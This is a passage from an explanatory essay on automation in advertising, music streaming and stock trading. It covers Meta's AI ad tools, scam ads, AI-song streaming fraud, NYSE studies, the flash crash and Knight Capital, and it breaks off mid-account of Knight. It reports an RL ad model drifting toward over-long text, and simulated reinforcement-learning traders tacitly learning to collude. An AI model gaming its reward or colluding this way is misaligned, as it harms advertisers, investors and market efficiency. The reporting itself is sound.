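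In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to let brands create and target advertisements entirely with AI by the end of 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports* (2025), a brand could supply a product image and a budget, and the software would generate the advertisement.

Meta had released much of this by late 2026. In June it introduced tools that make images, write text and test different versions (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Meta called the package "end-to-end", and Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, wrote that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. The tools come close to the plan, since an advertiser could give Advantage+ little more than a product photo. It's less clear how many businesses let the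 software run without checking what it makes.

### Training a model on clicks

The best evidence on what automated writing adds comes from an earlier test on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that suggests new versions of text an advertiser has written. All of the researchers worked at Meta at the time. Meta's previous model had learned by imitating examples of good advertisements. To train AdLlama, the team used past campaigns in which advertisers had tried several texts with the same picture, title and audience, so a difference in clicks probably came from the text. A separate reward model learned from these pairs to predict which text would get more clicks per view. AdLlama then learned to write text that maximised, on average,

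r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the original text, y is the new version and r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far AdLlama's word choices have moved from those of the model it started as, and α and β set the size of the two penalties. The team noticed that the model tended to write text that was too long, an example of the drift that Goodhart's law predicts, and added the length penalty to the objective.

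The ten-week test, which began in February 2024, randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or the imitation model. They created about 640,000 versions of their text. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7 per cent higher click rate than the others, roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent range for this increase from under 1 per cent to about 13 per cent, so the gain is probably real but could be small. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more versions, but not more advertisements. Some of the gain may come from those extra versions, because Facebook tries several and shows the ones that do best.

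In the auction example, if the watch seller's click rate rose by 6.7 per cent, it would pay about 37.5 cents a click instead of 40. But if the bookshop's click rate rose by as much, the watch seller's price would return to 40 cents and the platform would earn 6.7 per cent more per view. Advertisers would still get more clicks, but no cheaper than before.

Jiang and colleagues did not report sales. They describe the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. They also did not report whether the texts were accurate or whether users complained. El and Zou checked accuracy, but mostly with simulated audiences, so neither experiment shows how training on real clicks affects honesty. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the training didn't account for creativity, the advertiser's preferred tone or the variety of advertisements users see.

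The experiment also kept a person involved. Advertisers had to select each text before it could run, and they could edit it or ignore it. Someone who knows that a watch case isn't silicone can reject a version that says it is. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future reward could include how likely advertisers are to select a text. That might teach a model to avoid things advertisers usually reject, but not the facts about a particular watch. The system Zuckerberg described would not require advertisers to check the text.

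### Fraudulent advertising

Unlike honest advertisers, fraudulent ones have no reason to reject false claims, so the platform has to. In November 2025, Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* reported on internal documents from 2021 to 2025. In late 2024, Meta had projected that about 10 per cent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that it showed users 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, every day.

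Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the documents gave a selective view and that the revenue estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, according to Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising content so far in 2025. The documents include plans to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned advertising from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 5.8 per cent in 2027.

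A lack of human review explains some of the problem. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent. Most of these reports were not about paid advertisements, but they show how rarely Meta acted on what users reported. Meta had also laid off everyone on a team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone said that the company had since substantially expanded the staff working on scam advertising.

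But people or software had often already noticed the fraud. Meta's warning systems flagged much of it. One employee began a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints, but Reuters found that two of five accounts named in one issue were still active more than six months later. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, staff found that only 23 per cent broke its rules. The rest broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", so more reviewers applying the same rules would have allowed them.

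The threshold for a ban was also high. Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. Suppose that banning a fraudster prevents harm H and banning an honest business causes harm L. A ban is worthwhile if the chance of fraud, p, is above

p = L / (L + H)

A 95 per cent threshold for banning advertisers implies that a wrongful ban is as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. Of every 1,000 advertisers that the software rates as 90 per cent likely to be fraudulent, about 900 are fraudsters if its estimates are accurate, and all 1,000 can continue to bid. A high threshold protects honest small businesses, which may depend on Facebook for customers, but a ratio of 19 to 1 puts a lot of weight on protecting them.

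From 2024, Meta charged likely fraudsters who fell below the threshold more to win an auction. If the platform suspects the watch seller in the earlier example and cuts its score by a tenth, from $25 to $22.50, the seller still wins but pays about $22.20 per thousand views instead of $20. If the platform cuts the score by a quarter, to $18.75, the bookshop wins and pays $18.75. The milder penalty therefore brings in more money from a scam that still runs, while the stiffer one keeps the scam out at a small cost. Stone said that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced advertising revenue, which suggests that the penalties kept some scams out.

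They could not correct a related problem in the predictions. The software treats a click as a sign of interest, so someone who clicks on a scam is likely to see more of them, and the people most likely to fall for a scam may see the most.

The revenue incentive explains more than the lack of review or the threshold does, partly because it seems to have influenced both. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, about $135 million. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements that presented "higher legal risk", so under a strict limit the team could have removed less than 4 per cent of that income. Stone said the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

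Large advertisers also got more leniency. Meta could let a small advertiser collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before blocking it, while some big spenders collected more than 500. A big advertiser will collect more flags because it runs more advertisements, but Fortune (2025) describes documents that mention money directly. Meta reportedly would not penalise high-spending Chinese partners that ran scams, because of "high revenue impact".

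An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. The review gave no reasons, but Google also sells advertising through automated auctions, so automation alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Automation did let Meta sell ads to more advertisers than its staff could vet, but what Meta did about advertisers it already suspected seems to have depended mostly on how much revenue it was willing to give up.

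### Songs that nobody hears

Scam advertisements still need a person to click on them. In streaming fraud, software can make the songs and also play them.

Streaming services typically pay royalties from a shared pool, in proportion to each song's share of all streams. With a pool of $1 million and 100 million streams, each stream earns 1 cent. If a fraudster adds 10 million fake streams of their own songs, each stream earns about 0.91 cents. The fraudster collects about $91,000, and the other rights holders together lose the same amount.

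Fake plays can be profitable because a subscriber pays a flat fee. An account playing three-minute songs around the clock plays 14,400 songs a month. At half a cent each, those plays would bring in $72, several times the price of a typical subscription.

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran a scheme of this kind from 2017 to 2024. According to WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026), he paid people to register thousands of accounts under false names and used software to play his songs on them. The platforms looked for sudden jumps in a single song's plays, so he needed many songs. From about 2018, the head of an AI music company supplied them, at one point thousands a week. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* quotes a 2018 email in which Smith asked for "a TON of content with small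 amounts of Streams".

In April 2023, Smith's songs got about 81 million plays on YouTube Music's family plans, compared with 9.3 million for all of Taylor Swift's. Smith had uploaded hundreds of thousands of songs. Spread over 200,000 of them, 81 million plays would be only about 13 a day per song. Music Business Worldwide describes the earlier conviction of a Danish man who had used bots on 689 tracks. Spread over that many tracks, the same number of plays would be about 3,900 a day per track, which is much easier to spot. AI removed the main obstacle to hiding the fraud, which had been making enough songs.

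Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on 6 October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith must also give up about $8.1 million. Prosecutors had asked for at least 46 months, while his lawyers asked for probation and argued that the harm to each artist was negligible. Even if it was, the total loss was millions of dollars. No single artist is likely to notice a loss spread so thinly, so someone has to check the plays as a whole.

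A play is normally a rough measure of interest in a song. When a fraudster uses software to play the song, the count measures only how many accounts the fraudster can run and how many plays the platform fails to detect. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The song only has to pass as music, since its quality doesn't affect how often the bots play it.

A streaming service can't run entirely on automated listeners, though, because the fraud depends on money from real subscribers. If every account were fake, the fraudsters could get back only their own subscription fees, minus the platform's share.

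Deezer publishes the most detailed figures on how much AI-generated music reaches a platform. It received about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in late 2025, according to Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, and nearly 90,000 a year later. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported in October 2026 that these tracks made up more than half of all new tracks on peak days but only 1 to 3 per cent of plays. Dünya's *Müzik sektöründe yapay zekâ dolandırıcılığı patladı* reports that up to 85 per cent of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with about 8 per cent across the whole catalogue. If the 85 per cent figure still held, genuine plays of AI music would be well under 1 per cent of all plays.

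Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their low share doesn't show that listeners reject them. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Some people do listen to AI music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. However, a single track was enough to be counted, and some people may have saved it without knowing it was AI-generated, since 74 per cent of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

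Deezer withholds royalties for plays it identifies as fake, regardless of who made the song. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that AI music should still earn royalties when people choose to listen to it.

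## Algorithmic trading on ordinary days

A music service needs real listeners to pay for it, but a stock market can run with programs on both sides of every trade. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) automated its trading in steps and kept some floor traders long after other exchanges had none. Economists have found that letting software take over one human task there in 2003 made trading cheaper, while sending the remaining floor traders away in 2020 seems to have made prices slightly worse.

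### What specialists and floor brokers did

Each NYSE stock had a specialist, a market-maker whom the exchange put in charge of trading in it. Specialists announced the best prices on offer, executed most trades by hand and sometimes traded for themselves. Floor brokers acted for investors. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011) gives the example of a pension fund that wants to buy 30,000 IBM shares. The fund might have sent a broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a few shares at a time over the day, using their judgement to avoid driving up the price.

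Investors also suspected these people of profiting at their expense. Institutional Investor's *Trading Places* describes complaints about "pennying". Suppose a fund bids $45.90 for a large number of shares. A specialist who bids $45.91 buys first. If the price rises, the specialist profits, and if it starts to fall, the specialist can sell to the fund at $45.90 and lose only a cent a share.

Software took over much of this work from the late 1990s. A program splitting a large order chooses the time, price and size of each piece, sometimes at random, which makes the pattern harder to spot. A program quoting prices can watch other markets. If S&P 500 futures jump, it cancels its offer to sell IBM and posts a higher one before anyone can buy at the old price. Arbitrageurs, who profit when the prices of shares and index futures diverge, use software to try to buy at the old price, so both sides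 keep paying for more speed.

By 2007 algorithms accounted for perhaps a third of US trading volume, up from almost nothing ten years earlier. In the largest NYSE shares, electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to 250 a minute in late 2005. A notice in the Federal Register (2008) set out plans to replace specialists with designated market-makers, who would no longer hold other people's orders and could trade through an algorithm.

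### What a narrower spread saves

Hendershott and colleagues measure trading costs by the effective half-spread, the difference between a trade's price and the midpoint of the best bid and offer. From 2001 to 2005 it averaged 1.68 cents in the largest NYSE shares, which had an average price of $45.90. An investor who bought 1,000 of these shares and later sold them, with the midpoint unchanged, would have lost $16.80 on each trade, or $33.60 in total. A half-spread of 1 cent would have reduced the total to $20.

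### Automating the quote

Until 2003, clerks on the trading floor spent all day typing in most changes to the best price and could barely keep up. If a new electronic order changed the best price and nobody updated the quote within 30 seconds, the system updated it automatically. That is a long time for a trading program to work from an old price. New software called autoquote published every change immediately.

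The exchange introduced autoquote in stages, starting with six shares on 29 January 2003, adding more than 200 over the next two months and finishing on 27 May. Until then, some shares had autoquote and others didn't, so Hendershott and colleagues could compare the two groups on the same days and remove the effect of market-wide changes. Simply comparing spreads before and after autoquote would have been misleading, because share prices were rising in early 2003 for unrelated reasons. The exchange had fixed the order in late 2002, so it could not have chosen shares because their spreads were already narrowing that spring. Early shares were larger, busier and more likely to have a specialist who liked new technology, but they didn't differ noticeably in other ways.

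The study covers 1,082 shares. Among the largest fifth of companies, electronic messages rose by about 50 per cent. The quoted half-spread fell by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), and the effective half-spread fell by 0.17 basis points, or about 5 per cent of its average. The next two fifths had slightly larger falls in the effective half-spread. Hendershott and colleagues found no reliable effect in the smallest companies, perhaps because most of them made the switch on the last day, which left few shares to compare.

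A fall of 0.17 basis points would save the investor in the earlier example $1.56 of the $33.60. The largest fifth of companies numbered about 200, and about $112 million of each large company's shares traded per day. By a rough calculation, the total saving was nearly $100 million a year.

Traders who supplied liquidity earned more, although the researchers had expected the saving to come from programs undercutting human market-makers. Part of the effective half-spread covers liquidity suppliers' losses when the price moves against them soon after a trade, typically because the other side knew something they didn't, and they keep the rest. The table gives both parts for the largest stocks, in basis points. The last column shows the estimated effect of slightly more algorithmic trading, defined as $100 less trading volume for each electronic message.

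| | Average, 2001–2005 | Effect of more algorithmic trading |
|---|---|---|
| Effective half-spread | 3.67 | −0.18 |
| Part that covers losses | 2.71 | −0.53 |
| Part that suppliers keep | 0.96 | +0.35 |

These estimates can only describe small changes. Algorithmic trading typically varied by about 11 times that amount over the five years, and scaling the effect to match (11 times 0.53) would give a figure larger than the total losses.

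Hendershott and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Suppose a share is worth $50.00, and two pieces of news will each move its value up or down by 10 cents. A human market-maker who finds it too costly to follow the first piece must quote $49.80 and $50.20 to avoid a loss. A program follows it for free and, if the news is good, raises the bid to $49.95. If the second piece is bad, the share is worth $50.00 again, and someone who needs cash sells to the program at $49.95. The spread has narrowed from 40 cents to 25, yet the program makes 5 cents. The profit depends on there being few competing programs, which was probably the case in 2003 because new ones took time to build.

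Autoquote also gave fresher prices to people watching their screens, so the evidence that it narrowed spreads is stronger than the evidence that algorithms did. Hendershott and colleagues reply that people are unlikely to have sent so many extra messages, and that fresher prices alone should have widened the measured effective spread.

Autoquote removed very little human judgement. Specialists could still post their own prices at any time and still executed most trades by hand. The study supports the first two premises of the argument, that a human step was a bottleneck and that removing it improved the result. It provides little evidence about the unmeasured work in the third premise, because typing prices involved hardly any.

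### Closing the floor

The NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19. It was the only one of the 13 registered US exchanges that still used floor traders, according to the University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) reports that about 80 per cent of the exchange's volume was already electronic, and that floor brokers had fallen in number from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred. During the closure, the designated market-makers worked remotely, but the floor brokers could not execute trades.

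Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, treated this as an experiment. They used difference-in-differences, as He and colleagues did in their study of programmers, to compare NYSE shares with similar ones on Nasdaq, which was fully electronic throughout. Spreads on NYSE shares widened relative to those on Nasdaq. Pricing errors, the gaps between a share's trading price and its estimated underlying value, increased by 2 to 6 per cent.

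That is a small change, but people had been involved in only about a fifth of the trading. A pricing error also affects everyone who trades at that price, including investors who have never used a floor broker. A broker's client pays for a good price on one order, so nobody in the transaction pays for the more accurate prices that everyone else gets.

Dominik Roesch, one of the researchers, gave two reasons why the floor helps. People there pass on information that electronic systems don't carry, and clients can leave some decisions to a broker's judgement. A broker might notice, for example, that a rival who has been selling all morning seems to have finished. An order-splitting program has only the trade data, so it can't distinguish a seller who has finished from one who has only paused.

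The study's timing is a problem because the floor closed during one of the most turbulent months in the history of the stock market. *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened*, by Kolchin, reports that the average spread rose by 53 per cent during the pandemic. Brogaard and colleagues were looking for a small effect in the middle of this much larger one. Comparing NYSE shares with Nasdaq shares removes anything that affected both exchanges equally, but not anything that hit NYSE companies harder. Boeing, for example, is an NYSE company that did especially badly during the pandemic. Choosing similar Nasdaq companies reduces this problem but does not completely solve it.

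The closure also made D Orders unavailable. Floor brokers used this special order type to trade late in the closing auction, which sets each share's final price of the day, and it normally made up about a third of the auction's volume. Some of the damage may therefore have come from losing D Orders rather than conversation, and the exchange could in principle have offered them to everyone electronically.

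The floor reopened in two stages, which helps to separate these explanations. On 26 May about a quarter of the brokers returned, behind masks and plexiglass, and D Orders became available again. The market-makers did not return until mid-June, according to NYSE's *Q1 2021 Options Review* (2021). If only D Orders mattered, the first stage should have repaired most of the damage. Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages and concluded that talking in person passes on valuable information that algorithms lack. However, the stages differed in several ways at once, and the market was also calming down, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the closure itself.

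Researchers also disagree about the closing auction. Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that price changes in the NYSE's closing auction were more likely to reverse afterwards than those in Nasdaq's, a sign that the closing price was wrong. They blame large late orders from floor brokers, which leave other traders little time to respond. While the floor was closed, the exchange's guide to the final price, published shortly before the close, became more accurate. Roesch, by contrast, reported that auction quality got worse. The two studies may have measured different aspects of the auction, since a guide price can become more accurate while the final price becomes less so. But Hu and Murphy's results suggest that some of what brokers did at the close came at other traders' expense.

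### Programs that learn not to compete

Trading programs traditionally follow rules that people wrote. Some newer ones use reinforcement learning to learn their own strategies from the profits they make. Several such programs might learn to compete less with each other, even without communicating, as the pricing programs mentioned earlier did in simulations.

The incentive comes from the way trading reveals information. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 1 cent, and both pay the price after it has moved. If v is the $1 gap, λ is the price rise per share, X is the total they buy and x is the amount that one of them buys, that trader's profit is

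x(v − λX)

| | Shares each buys | Price rise | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 33,333 | 67 cents | $11,111 |
| Both hold back | 25,000 | 50 cents | $12,500 |
| One buys more | 37,500 and 25,000 | 62.5 cents | $14,063 and $9,375 |

Both traders do better by holding back, but each would do even better by buying more while the other holds back. Holding back also makes the price less informative, because the price moves only half of the way to the share's true value instead of two-thirds.

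In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. Yang (2025), in slides discussing the paper, describes the set-up as an endlessly repeated version of a standard trading game from 1985. The simulated traders learned to under-react to their information and earned more than they would have by competing.

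The programs reached this outcome in two ways, the first of which uses punishment. If the price moves more than it would if everyone were holding back, the programs take this as a sign that someone has bought too much, and all of them trade aggressively for a while. In the example, buying more gains a trader about $1,560 once, while a return to full competition costs about $1,390 a round, so two rounds of punishment are enough to deter it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey, reports that this happens only when price efficiency and differences in information are not too high. The programs have to detect the extra buying from the price, which is harder when many other things are moving it.

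The second way, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity", needs no punishment. Suppose a program trades aggressively a few times, happens to lose money and gives up on the strategy. It won't discover that it was unlucky, because it no longer tries the strategy. If all the programs learn in the same way, they may all end up trading too cautiously. According to the survey, this can persist even in efficient markets. It resembles the loss of variety described earlier, since a trader who learned differently could buy more and keep the profit.

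Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the Wharton paper's summary rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This objection to the word is fair, and it matters legally because competition law mostly targets agreements. It doesn't affect the finding that prices are less informative and trading is more expensive.

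It is less clear whether this happens outside a simulation. The simulated programs compete with the same rivals repeatedly in a market whose rules never change, whereas real firms replace their programs, new rivals arrive and people intervene. Learning can also take a long time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms setting product prices and found that their programs could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. That would take about 137 years at one price a day but about 14 hours at one a second, so learning time is a less serious obstacle in fast markets. But the programs learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period deviation unprofitable in only 36 per cent of Frick's simulations.

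Adding more trading programs might not prevent collusion. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) notes that prices don't necessarily fall to the competitive level as more programs are added. The 2021 review *Algorithmic collusion* cited work pointing out the lack of empirical evidence for algorithmic collusion in trading. In simulations, programs can learn to collude under certain conditions, but the simulations don't show how often those conditions occur in real markets.

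Human traders have colluded too. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that Nasdaq's human dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. The US Justice Department later used recordings of dealers' telephone calls as evidence against them. Programs that learn to hold back from competing would leave no such recordings, so investigators would have to rely on prices or on the programs.

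### Routine trades and difficult ones

Because most trades are routine, full automation can lower the average cost of trading even if it makes difficult trades more expensive. Suppose software saves 1 cent a share on 95 of every 100 trades, but the other five are difficult and cost 10 cents a share more without a person. If all the trades are the same size, automating everything saves an average of 0.45 cents a share. Keeping people for the five difficult trades would save 0.95 cents, before paying their wages. An investor who compared average costs before and after full automation would see a saving and have no reason to suspect that a larger one was possible.

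The numbers are invented, but the NYSE's remaining brokers seem to have been most useful in difficult cases. On the day the brokers returned in May 2020, Hertz and LATAM Airlines both opened late after regulators had halted trading in their shares. The NYSE says brokers accounted for more than 27 per cent of the volume in each of those opening auctions. The exchange has an interest in promoting its floor, and two auctions are not much evidence. A high share of the volume also doesn't prove that the brokers improved the price.

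Studies of ordinary days can also miss problems that affect the whole market at once. Hendershott and colleagues note that markets were fairly calm when autoquote was introduced, and warn that programs supplying liquidity might switch off when prices plunge. Some human market-makers on Nasdaq did much the same during the crash of 1987, when they stopped answering their telephones.

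## Trading failures that outran human intervention

The flash crash in US share prices on 6 May 2010 lasted about half an hour, and on 1 August 2012 faulty software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. People were watching in both cases and couldn't keep up. But both failures also depended on decisions people had made earlier, under much less time pressure, such as letting a program sell at any price and leaving obsolete code on a server.

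### A sell order with no price limit

Share prices had been falling for most of 6 May 2010 because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and selling it protected the company against a further fall in the shares it held. The main official account of what happened next is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two commissions that regulate US futures and securities markets.

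The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly this completed the order. Tying sales to volume usually makes sense, because a busy market tends to have more buyers. Over the previous three days, about 5,900 contracts had changed hands in an average minute. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and completed the order in two hours and 20 minutes. But volume had soared, so it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute.

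The program used volume as a proxy for willing buyers, which became misleading as buyers grew scarce because much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, who bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Suppose they pass 1,000 contracts around ten times. Volume rises by 10,000 and the program sells another 900 contracts, although no long-term investor has bought anything. Something like this happened just before 2:45:28. In about 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of total volume, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. The 9 per cent rule called for the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts in response to that volume alone.

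The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. According to the CFTC and SEC report, it had then combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, the whole order took about 20 minutes. The two sales offer something close to a comparison of the same job with and without people, which is rare, but the comparison is imperfect because the market was under more stress in May and the program followed a cruder rule. A program with a price limit might have done as well as the human traders.

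### Five seconds without trading

By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number that morning. The mutual fund's program alone was selling that many contracts about every 23 seconds.

At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its software checks for chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next order. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six points, about half a per cent, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

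Selling pressure eased during the five-second pause and more buyers appeared. The price steadied when trading resumed, then began to rise, and by 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

The timing suggests that the five-second pause stopped the fall, though buyers might have returned at that price anyway. Five seconds is long enough for programs to place new orders and for a trader at a screen to decide that the price looks cheap. The pause can't have helped by letting people work out why the market was collapsing, because five seconds is too short for that.

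The mutual fund's program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell after the pause, more than it had already sold. Kyle points out in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the sale lasted through the crash and the rebound. Heavy selling was therefore not enough to push prices down once buyers had returned.

Individual shares had no such pause at 2:45, and some continued to fall. Arbitrageurs had spread the decline by buying cheap E-minis and selling the matching shares. Many trading firms' systems then stopped automatically because prices had moved so sharply, which gave staff time to check their data and risks. Stopping was sensible for each firm and put a person back in charge. But because many firms stopped at once, much of the demand for shares disappeared, so in this case the human checks made the market as a whole less stable.

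Some of the remaining bids were stub quotes, prices far below the market that market-makers post when they must quote but don't want to trade. Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had been worth about $40, briefly traded at one cent. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. According to preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010), there were about 7.1 million trades in those 20 minutes, so roughly one in 350 was this far off.

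Exchanges later cancelled those extreme trades. They needed a cutoff and set it at 60 per cent away from the earlier price, so they did not cancel sales made at half that price.

### What the fastest traders did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, across more than 15,000 accounts. Among accounts that bought and sold all day without ever holding much, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34 per cent of volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

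Over the four days, the high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower accounts of the same type, which the study calls market makers, never more than about 1,500. Neither group could absorb an order for 75,000 contracts. Most of the excess went to traders who probably sold shares at the same time, which is how the fall reached the stock market.

The study is best known for finding that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern during the crash. On all four days they tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling. Market makers normally did the opposite, but their pattern changed on 6 May. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further, while market makers held what they had bought until after the pause.

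This result suggests that the high-frequency traders neither panicked nor attacked the market, which is a partial defence of them. But the same behaviour had a different effect once few buy orders were left. Selling 2,000 contracts would have used up less than 2 per cent of the buy orders waiting that morning. By 2:45:28, 2,000 contracts was nearly twice what the remaining buy orders could fill. A person who noticed how few buyers remained might have held back, or might have sold even faster.

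The data include only completed trades, so they can't show who cancelled orders to buy, which matters in a crash in which buyers withdrew. The study also isn't fully independent of the official account, because the regulators drew on an early version of the study.

### Arguments about the cause

In 2015 US prosecutors brought 22 charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. Sarao had adapted commercial software to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them. This practice, called spoofing, creates a false impression that many people want to sell. On the day of the crash, his orders were worth about $200 million, and he replaced or modified them 19,000 times. The CFTC concluded that he "was at least significantly responsible for the order imbalances" in the market. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

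The trading records that Kirilenko and colleagues used would not have revealed Sarao's spoofing, because spoof orders are meant never to become trades. The spoofing was a form of adversarial Goodhart, because programs used the number of waiting sell orders to gauge how many people wanted to sell, and Sarao could fake that number cheaply.

But Sarao had allegedly been doing this since 2009 without causing a crash on other days. His orders were also worth only about a twentieth as much as the mutual fund's. They may have further weakened the market, but they don't explain why it collapsed at 2:45 that afternoon.

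Analysts also disagree about the mutual fund's order. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program never sold immediately at the best available bid, but posted offers and waited for buyers. Waiting for buyers pushes the price down less directly. A later study by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that about half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at whatever price is available. Menkveld and Yueshen also argued that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken during the crash, which would have made arbitrageurs less willing to buy. Other researchers found that trading had become unusually risky for market-makers several hours before the crash.

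Bart Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, commented on the joint report in *Crash Cart* and concluded that there was "no one culprit". That seems right, although it doesn't mean that every factor mattered equally. A huge, unusually fast sale in a market already short of buyers is well documented, but how much Sarao or the high-frequency traders added is much less certain.

### Knight Capital's old code

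The Knight failure has a clearer cause, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail. The findings were part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. A Knight router called SMARS split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges until each order was filled. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, due to start on 1 August.

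Knight meant the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once a customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so any server that still had the old code would run it by mistake.

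The router ran on eight servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of them, and nobody checked the work.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before trading opened, when an internal system began sending staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even someone who did might not have recognised Power Peg, a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier.

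When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order had been filled. It kept sending new orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but it didn't send this information to the router.

Senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. They couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account holding them collected trades from several sources. The screen they used to monitor risk fell behind when volume was high. It also didn't show each account's limit or raise an alarm when Knight exceeded one. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff searched for the problem while the router was still trading.

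Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

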